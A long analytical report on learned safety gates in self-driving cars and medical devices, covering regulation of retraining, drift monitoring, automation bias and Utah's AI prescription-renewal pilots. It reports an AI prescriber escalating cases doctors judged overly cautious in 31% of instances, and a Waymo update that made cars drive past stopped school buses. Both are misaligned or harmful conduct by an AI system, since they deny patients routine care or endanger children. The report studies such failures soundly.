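Suppose a gate that blocks merges at a risk score of 1% has caught 30,000 dangerous merges in a row. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.8%, the scores stay the same, so the stricter gate would still have caught all 30,000. It will also block more merges needlessly, so the earlier evidence on needless blocks no longer holds. If the developer raises the threshold to 1.5%, some of the 30,000 may now get through, but the developer can identify them by comparing the stored scores with the new threshold. Both changes alter when the fallback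 starts, so the developer also has to recheck the timing.

Retraining changes a gate's scores. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so adjusting them to fit more daytime merges also shifts its scores for merges facing a low sun. In this invented example, the developer retrains a gate on a large new batch of ordinary driving data and tests the old and new versions on the same 20,000 merges.

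| Errors | Old gate | Retrained gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong permissions in ordinary light (of 980) | 49 | 29 |
| Wrong permissions in glare (of 20) | 4 | 12 |
| Needless blocks (of 19,000) | 950 | 760 |
| All errors (of 20,000) | 1,003 (5.0%) | 801 (4.0%) |

The retrained gate makes fewer errors overall, including fewer wrong permissions, but in glare it permits 60% of dangerous merges, up from 20%. If half of the controller's dangerous proposals on the road come in glare, the share the gate permits rises from 12.5% to about 31%.

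Counting glare cases separately exposes the problem, if somebody labelled them. But with only five glare cases, a rise from one miss to three could easily be chance. If a developer splits the results into 40 conditions and tests each at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look worse by chance even if nothing has changed, so the developer can't reject every update that does worse somewhere.

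The evidence for a gate can also stop being valid even if the gate doesn't change. In the City simulation, further training of the controller reduced the share of crashes that an unchanged gate prevented.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar case at Waymo. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles when a release on 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus as obstructions, and they drove on. The existing features caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions.

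The August release probably doesn't account for every violation. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that at least one came before the release.

### Approving changes in advance

A US device maker can ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It keeps the three-part structure of the FDA's December 2024 version, which sets out the procedure in detail:

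1. The manufacturer describes each planned change, such as retraining on new data to reduce false alarms.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. The manufacturer later makes the change and runs the tests. If the device passes, the manufacturer can release the update without another application. If it fails and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer records this and does not release the update.

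A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal. FDA officials explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the plans are optional. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had already authorised some plans through all three of its main routes to market.

The 2024 guidance calls for tests against both the original device and the most recent version. Testing against the original prevents a slow decline. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the version before it, ten updates could take a gate's detection rate from 95% to 85% without failing a test.

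In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms from software that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive care patients. The plan requires average sensitivity to stay within a set margin of the original. The retrained merge gate would pass a similar test, because it blocks fewer safe merges and its overall detection rate rises from 94.7% to 95.9%. The test would reveal the problem only if the plan set a separate limit for glare. The FDA asks which high-risk groups and difficult cases the manufacturer will test, but the manufacturer has to identify the right ones before retraining.

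### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

Vehicle makers in countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) must have a certified system for managing software updates. They assess each update separately. According to the software company itemis, this includes updates installed by cable in a workshop.

The manufacturer first works out which approved systems the update could affect. It then checks whether the approval documents need changing, whether existing test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must get an extension or a new approval from the authority. It must also record the update's purpose, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation.

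The manufacturer is therefore the first to judge whether the old test results still apply. Arguably, they never do for a retrained gate. But the authority may have tested only a few dozen scenarios, and a gate that retraining made worse only in glare would probably pass them again, so a manufacturer could argue that the results still hold.

The UN working party's paper on AI makes that argument harder to sustain. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper describes retraining as producing a new version that needs fresh verification, validation and assessment, followed by a controlled update under Regulation 156. Under an earlier, looser draft from 2023, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, AI updates were not to change certified functions significantly unless the manufacturer resumed certification. The newer paper appears to describe how the industry should work rather than impose a rule.

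The table shows how both procedures apply to three changes. The medical equivalent of a wider operational design domain is a new group of patients or a new use.

| Change | US medical device | Vehicle under UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | No new application if the plan covers it and the device passes; otherwise a new one if safety could be significantly affected | Manufacturer assesses the effect on approval, validates and records the update |
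| Retrained risk model | As above, with data, retraining method and comparisons fixed in the plan | New version, with fresh validation and assessment; extended approval if affected |
| Wider operating domain | Usually a new application | New evidence and, in practice, an extended approval |

An EU manufacturer must describe the operational design domain in its approval documents, so adding snow to the domain would change those documents and involve the approval authority. The FDA is similarly strict about wider uses. In its intensive care example, the retrained model turns out to predict deterioration before it starts, which the original could not do. The manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan contained no tests for it.

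The FDA's method has a clear advantage for a learned gate because the manufacturer has to choose the pass mark before seeing the results and therefore cannot pick whichever measure makes the new version look best. Under Regulation 156, an authority that gets involved can examine the version that will go on the road, including weaknesses nobody predicted. A vehicle maker could get both benefits by agreeing on a test plan with the authority before retraining.

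Testing remains a burden under both procedures. A developer who retrains every month and needs 30,000 new dangerous cases each time would need 360,000 a year. Reusing one hidden test set requires fewer cases but risks tuning the gate to that set, so the FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

### Does any approved product learn while in use?

A "locked" model gives the same output for the same input until someone installs a new version, while a continuously learning model keeps changing as it receives new data.

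Omnipod 5 and the iLet adapt insulin dosing to the individual patient, but there seems to be no public example of an approved gate that retrains its own risk estimate while in use.

The FDA's guidance allows for automatic updates, including ones that differ between hospitals or patients, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on how far such updates can go. But all its examples are hypothetical, so they do not show that the agency has authorised a continuously learning device. For vehicles, the UN paper rules out incremental training on the road for regulated safety systems.

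If every car retrained its own gate, a fleet of 1,000 would soon have 1,000 different versions, none of which had passed the original test. The retraining data would also be misleading, because it would not show how blocked merges would have turned out and could count near misses as safe.

### Spotting a drifting gate

A locked gate can also get worse, because roads, patients and sensors change. To detect this, the manufacturer needs to record each decision, along with the risk score, the threshold, the software version, the main inputs and what happened next.

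The European Commission distinguishes between in-service monitoring, where the manufacturer gathers evidence of safety from its own and other data, and in-service reporting, where it passes evidence to the authorities. The new UN texts require both. GlobalAutoRegs reports that draft guidance from May 2026 includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, and that in October the Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet. Such a plan makes sense for software because one bad update can put the same fault in every car.

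The FDA asks medical device manufacturers how they will track harm after each update, changes in particular groups of patients, and wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events. It also asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

A change in how often the gate blocks actions is likely to be the quickest warning. Suppose a fleet proposes 10,000 merges a day and its gate normally blocks 500. Chance alone would usually move that count by no more than about 45, so a fall to 400 would stand out within a day, although weather and traffic also affect the count. The drop might mean that the controller has improved or that the gate has stopped detecting danger. Passengers would notice only a smoother ride in either case. To distinguish the two, it would help to check whether the spread of scores has shifted, whether drivers behind are braking hard more often, and whether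 the gate disagrees more often with an independent sensor.

Counting wrong permissions directly is much slower. If one proposed merge in 1,000 is dangerous and the gate misses 5% of those, it wrongly permits one merge across the fleet every two days. If the miss rate doubled, it would take about a month to be confident of the change, even if somebody noticed every case.

Usually nobody notices when the gate wrongly permits a merge. If the van's driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report, and the log shows only a low risk score followed by a completed merge. The school bus violations came to light partly because the buses had cameras that record illegal passing. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such cameras on a bus that a Waymo car and five other vehicles passed during a stop on 12 January. No comparable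 cameras record merges into gaps that are too small.

Waymo's own monitoring also found the problem, though slowly. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo began installing the fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first case, and finished on 17 November. The company knows of 12 related citations and no collisions, so monitoring collisions alone would not have revealed the problem.

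A manufacturer can look for harmless errors by having people review a random sample of permitted actions. This would work well for the X-ray software ChestLink. At the error rate in the Danish study, rereading 100 released reports should reveal about eight errors. For the merging fleet, reviewers would have to watch about 20,000 recordings to find one error. They could concentrate on merges that scored just below the threshold or made another driver brake, but they would then miss some wrongly permitted merges that scored far below it.

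### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case written before launch goes out of date as these records accumulate. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose linking each claim to the evidence and monitors that support it. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, or confidence in a claim drops below a set level such as 0.95, the claim reopens. After a software update, an impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers decide which need a new proof, simulation or manual review.

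If the merging car's gate were retrained, the braking trials would still be valid, and so would the bound on computing time if the network stayed the same size. The miss rate, the warning time and the overlap with the controller's failures would all need new evidence. Tracking this by hand is slow and error-prone, so software that identified the affected claims would be useful.

The proposal is still mostly a design. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used before deployment, and they demonstrated it on a scenario in which a robot inspects nuclear stores. Their software rewrites parts of the argument when one type of formal check gives a new result, while engineers link results from the other type by hand. They have not tried it on a retrained neural network. They also cite earlier work which found that analyses of a change's impact tend to mark more of the safety case as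 affected than necessary. Some of that caution is warranted for a retrained gate, because a change to the weights can alter the score in any situation.

Field data can also create false confidence. A monitor that counts every month without a crash as favourable evidence will steadily raise confidence in a gate whose wrong permissions have so far hurt nobody. Reviewed samples of permitted merges would be better evidence, but at an error rate of one in 20,000 they would take a long time to reopen a claim.

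## Can a learned gate permit actions without human confirmation?

Reviewing permitted actions afterwards finds errors slowly. Having a person approve each action before the system carries it out adds safety only if the person notices when the gate is wrong, and in experiments people often miss these errors.

### How often people catch a wrong recommendation

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group gave the correct rating. The last column is calculated from the other two,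 assuming 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Somebody who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did slightly better. They corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions but also changed about 18% of the right ones. If the AI had been wrong once in 100 cases and they had changed suggestions at the same rates, they would have changed almost 40 right suggestions for every wrong one they corrected.

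Many of those rejections might not matter, since neighbouring ratings can lead to the same treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation with trainee radiologists, allows for this by grouping ratings that call for the same management. The figures of about 80% come from readings with correct advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without advice.

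Other studies find the same tendency, though its size varies a lot. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites one in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Those clinicians caught a far larger share of errors than the radiologists did. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. In another experiment, on pathology, AI improved performance overall but misled readers on hard cases, where a second opinion would be most useful.

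Confirmation can also create confidence without any checking. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. In a hospital's records, such a case would look as if two readers had agreed independently.

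A person who sees the gate's output first is therefore a poor independent check, because the output can cause the person's error. Reviewers could record their decisions before seeing the gate's, but this gives up most of the time the gate was supposed to save. A quicker option is to insert known errors into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Anyone who relies on human confirmation in a safety case should know that detection rate.

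### Is there time to check?

Drivers may also have too little time to confirm an action. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 people in a motorway simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when asked to do so in non-urgent conditions. The merging car in the running example has a van three seconds behind it, so the gap would close before most drivers understood the traffic well enough to approve the merge.

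Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, until an obstacle appeared that the car would not avoid. Twenty-one of them crashed into it while looking at it. Reminders had kept them watching the road, but they apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. These experiments tested supervision, and nobody seems to have tested drivers who must confirm every merge, but those drivers would need the same understanding of the traffic.

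Some actions can wait for human confirmation. A chest X-ray can usually wait hours for a radiologist, and a prescription renewal can wait days. A driverless car that has stopped behind a delivery van can wait for a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre, as EU rules allow. A patient about to eat can check whether the carbohydrate figure used to calculate a proposed insulin dose is plausible. Confirmation is practical in these cases, and it is worthwhile if it catches enough errors to justify the delay and cost.

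A person can't carefully check a merge at speed, a shock to a heart in ventricular fibrillation or an insulin adjustment at 3 a.m. before it happens. A pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, and no patient could examine them all. Requiring confirmation for such actions either prevents them or leads people to approve them without checking.

### Authority to block and authority to permit

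Letting a learned gate block actions is much easier to justify than letting it permit them without human confirmation. Suppose software proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 proposals, and a nurse who checks every dose catches 90% of the dangerous ones. One proposal in 10,000 then leads to a dangerous dose. Now add a gate that catches 80% of dangerous doses, with errors independent of the nurse's. If the gate can only block, and the nurse still checks everything it lets through, the rate falls fivefold to one in 50,000. If the gate replaces the nurse, the rate doubles to one in 5,000.

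A gate that can only block can still do harm indirectly. If the nurse becomes less careful because the gate is there, and now catches only half of the dangerous doses, the rate goes back to one in 10,000, the same as without the gate. The gate's needless blocks would then make patients worse off overall.

For heart devices, AbuBaha and colleagues propose having a learned policy suggest treatments and a supervisor, built from rules or a model of the patient, veto any that fall outside approved limits. They consider this far more feasible than unrestricted autonomy. Bloomfield and Rushby's preference for placing as little trust as possible in learned parts also supports this design. But the learned policy still chooses whether and when to act within those limits.

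Blocking is not a safe default when it is itself dangerous, as when a defibrillator withholds a needed shock or a car brakes halfway into the next lane. Suppose the chance of a crash is 1% if the car finishes the merge and 3% if it brakes. A gate that blocks any action with a risk above 0.5% would stop the merge, even though braking is more dangerous. In such cases the gate needs a good risk estimate for both actions, and the developer can't defend a low threshold as cautious.

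Designers can sometimes restore the distinction by adding a milder action. AbuBaha and colleagues describe a trial of 634 patients with implanted defibrillators in which a burst of rapid pacing ended about 70% of fast ventricular tachycardias without a shock, and patients did not faint more often. The device could try pacing first and deliver a shock only if pacing failed. A car might similarly hold its position within the lane for another second, but that works only before it has committed to the merge.

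### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is openly testing the removal of human confirmation for prescription renewals, which leave time for a person to check. Since January 2026, a chatbot made by Doctronic has handled renewals of about 190 medicines for Utah residents. Utah and federal law reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state had to waive its own rules. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

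The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure for renewing prescriptions with software. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software compares the photo with a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or escalates the request to a doctor. The software is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Another language model reviews the conversations for safety problems.

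Physician review ends in stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required level for any measure. As written, the first stage ends after 250 patients, whatever the doctors find. The state can limit the risk by adding safeguards or ending the agreement at any time, but the agreement leaves the standard for passing to be decided after the results are in.

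Accounts of the rule also differ. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class beforehand. If those are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors would review 2,250 renewals beforehand instead of 250.

A second Utah pilot has firmer rules. Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce. This is an improvement because the system can fail these thresholds, but the samples are small. Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, and with 95% confidence its true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%. It could pass the second with nine in 1,000, which is consistent with a rate of about 1.6%.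 An error that seriously harms one patient in 10,000 would most likely not appear in either stage.

### What the pilot has found so far

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two doctors found the decision appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Doctors judged 31% of the cases the AI escalated on clinical grounds to be overly cautious.

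The 97% is generous because a second doctor could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but apparently nobody rechecked the 91% that the first doctor had approved, where automation bias would hide errors. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged the information its AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the doctor could both miss it and count as agreeing. Both of Doctronic's percentages would fall short of the 98% that Legion has to reach.

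Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives later figures, for January to September, drawing on an investigation published by the Utah radio station KUER. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but in 13 of the reviewed renewals, reviewers flagged a safety concern and both doctors disagreed with the AI. If doctors reviewed all of the completed renewals, that is more than 2% of them. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state.

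About seven months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, doctors were still approving every prescription renewal beforehand. Most of the published results therefore describe an AI with human confirmation and provide little evidence about what happens without it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months in, reported no robust evidence of benefits yet. It also reported that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users try to trick the system, although the state thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely.

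### What doctors and the state disagree about

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven of its members called for a halt, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied in a letter that each such agreement is a "controlled test" and that doctors were still reviewing every refill. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

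Much of the dispute concerns data the software doesn't have. The national record shows which medicines a patient collected, but not blood tests or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who say that rules cannot escalate a case based on data missing from the system.

Utah considered requiring patients to give Doctronic access to their health records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that ordinary renewals often rely on little more information than Doctronic would have without those records. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone, and busy clinics approve requests in batches. A requirement would also exclude people with no regular doctor, 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their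 records or book a free video visit, but let them refuse.

The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, and critics of automation often skip it. But the memorandum acknowledges that an emergency refill is a poor comparison, because missing information matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The memorandum is also inconsistent. It justifies the drug list by saying it excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then calls for blood tests before further refills of the diuretic chlorthalidone and for current results on file for three drugs that prevent clots.

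The office's remedies for the riskier drugs are sensible, and most are fixed rules. The office wants flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, taken off the list. Any sign of bleeding in a patient on one of the three anti-clotting drugs would send the request to a doctor. These limits would hold even if the AI judged the patient poorly, as long as patients answer the questions accurately.

Outside opinion of the pilot is mixed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the safeguards meaningful and the pilot a measured step. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that he does not oppose AI prescribing but wants standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Adam Oskowitz, who co-founded Doctronic, envisions each doctor managing thousands more patients while the AI handles routine work.

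The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, opposes renewals without a doctor's prior approval until independent evidence shows that they are safe. It rightly says that agreement with doctors does not establish safety. It also warns that automation bias leads clinicians to trust software too much. This bias is a good reason to distrust the pilot's agreement figures, but it also weakens the college's preferred safeguard, because a doctor who trusts the software too much is less likely to catch its errors.

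### Testing the argument for unconfirmed permission

The argument for letting a learned gate permit actions alone needs five premises:

1. Testing can show that the gate's error rate is low enough.
2. The fallback is safe.
3. The system acts only in conditions that somebody has defined and tested.
4. People will notice when it fails.
5. A human check would not do better.

The first premise is easiest to support when errors are common and mild, or when a library of cases has agreed answers. Insulin pumps meet the first condition and heart rhythm detectors the second. Merging into traffic meets neither, and by the earlier calculation a developer might need 30,000 dangerous cases without a miss. Advocates can fairly reply that nobody demands such proof of human drivers or doctors, so the natural test is to compare results directly. A state could randomly assign patients to AI or ordinary renewal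 and count hospital admissions, which would be far more convincing than agreement rates. A driverless fleet's crashes can be compared with those of human drivers, but as Koopman argues, a good average can hide extra risk for pedestrians.

The second premise depends on whether the fallback is safe at the moment the gate blocks. Sending an unclear X-ray to a radiologist is safe if the clinic follows it up, and referring a prescription renewal to a doctor is safe if the patient has a few days of tablets left. Both rely on a person being available, so a service that expands quickly can refer more cases than the people available can handle. If Doctronic handled a million requests a month and still escalated 28%, doctors would have 280,000 to review each month, and the company would be under pressure to escalate less. Oskowitz has already said that the company can "tune the system" in response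 to overly cautious decisions, but a looser threshold would need new evidence.

Bounded conditions are harder to enforce than to write down. Software can check a drug list exactly, but it has to rely on what patients say to apply a limit such as "patients whose condition has not changed". A car that judges wetness with a camera has the same difficulty with "dry roads". Blocking whenever the gate is unsure helps only if the gate can detect the uncertainty, and a patient who is confident but wrong gives no warning. The premise of bounded conditions is therefore strongest where an independent record or sensor enforces the boundary.

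The fourth premise looks weak in nearly every case. Suppose Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month in the final stage and one in 200 was unsafe. A 5% sample would include an unsafe renewal about once every four months. If automation bias made reviewers miss half of these, they would find one about every eight months. Patients may complain, but someone whose kidneys slowly worsen may not connect this with a refill. Errors are easier to detect with a heart device, because a patient notices a needless shock. Reviewers can't learn what happened to a patient from a sample of conversations, so the obvious fix is to track outcomes, for instance by linking renewals to later hospital visits.

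The mammography results support the fifth premise, but only for a person who sees little besides the gate's answer. A doctor who opens the patient's record brings information that the gate lacks, and Utah's reviewers asked for such information in 9% of cases. A second objection is that even a weak check catches some errors. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45% of the wrong suggestions, and a check that stopped 45% of dangerous renewals would be worth having if it took a few minutes. This objection seems sound to me where there is time for a check. Where there isn't, as in a merge, the human check would be late or inattentive, and the premise is probably true.

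### Who answers for harm?

Even a gate that satisfied all five premises would sometimes permit an action that hurt someone. When a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and an insurer. According to Nonalgorithmic, the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers count five parties involved in Utah: the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

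The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But the state has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, and has exempted the AI from the usual duty to keep a patient medical record. In its memorandum, the state found that the company's terms disclaimed malpractice liability and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state asked Doctronic to drop both terms for renewals. In August the researchers still reported a cap on damages and compulsory individual arbitration.

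Supporters of automation reply that the law can name a responsible party. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. That presumption would help someone injured by a learned gate whose weights no expert can interpret.

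Naming a responsible company answers the accountability objection better than human confirmation does. A doctor who approves hundreds of renewals a day, or a driver with three seconds to accept a merge, would be blamed for harm they had no real chance to prevent. The Uber safety driver in Tempe was at fault for looking at a phone, but Uber had also designed a system that depended on the driver's constant attention.

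### How far do existing precedents go?

Regulators have already accepted several systems that act without confirmation. They differ in how much depends on a learned judgement.

| System | What the learned part decides | Fixed limits | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ insulin pump | Little; the forecast uses a model of the body | Glucose thresholds and dose caps | Patients' glucose in a trial |
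| Jewel defibrillator | Whether the rhythm needs a shock | Repeated detections and a delay in which the patient can defer | Error rates on recordings; few wrong shocks in a trial |
| IDx-DR eye screening | Whether to refer the patient | Preset goals for the trial, but no second check on a negative result | Diagnoses in a trial |
| ChestLink X-ray reports | Whether an X-ray is normal | Releases only high-confidence normal reports | Comparison with radiologists |
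| Driverless taxis | Much of the driving; the learned share of the checks is mostly unpublished | Limits from physics and traffic law | Company safety cases and fleet crash rates |
| Doctronic renewals | Whether a renewal is appropriate | Drug list and prescription match | Agreement with the company's doctors |

Control-IQ contains little machine learning, and the taxis' crash rates don't show the gate's effect separately. The Jewel and IDx-DR are the closest precedents, because permission depends on a learned judgement whose error rates the FDA examined. Each answers one narrow question, and experts can determine the correct answer from a recording or an image. They can't do the same for a merge, because the right decision depends on what other drivers do next.

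### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, with measures suited to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 14 requires confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The drafters evidently chose not to require confirmation for high-risk systems in general.

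An AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for all but the lowest-risk devices. A wearable defibrillator would be high-risk. As evidence of human oversight, its maker could cite the button that defers a shock, the clinic's ability to review events and the option of taking the device off. None of these helps a patient who is already unconscious, so the maker would have to argue that oversight before and after the event is enough. The wording about context leaves room for that argument, but nobody has tested it yet.

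The Act's detailed requirements, including Article 14, do not apply directly to vehicles. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. For now, the limits on what a remote operator may confirm come from the type-approval regulation.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and many of its provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. These now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Devices already on sale by then fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly, which gives manufacturers some reason to leave an old gate unchanged even when retraining would make it safer.
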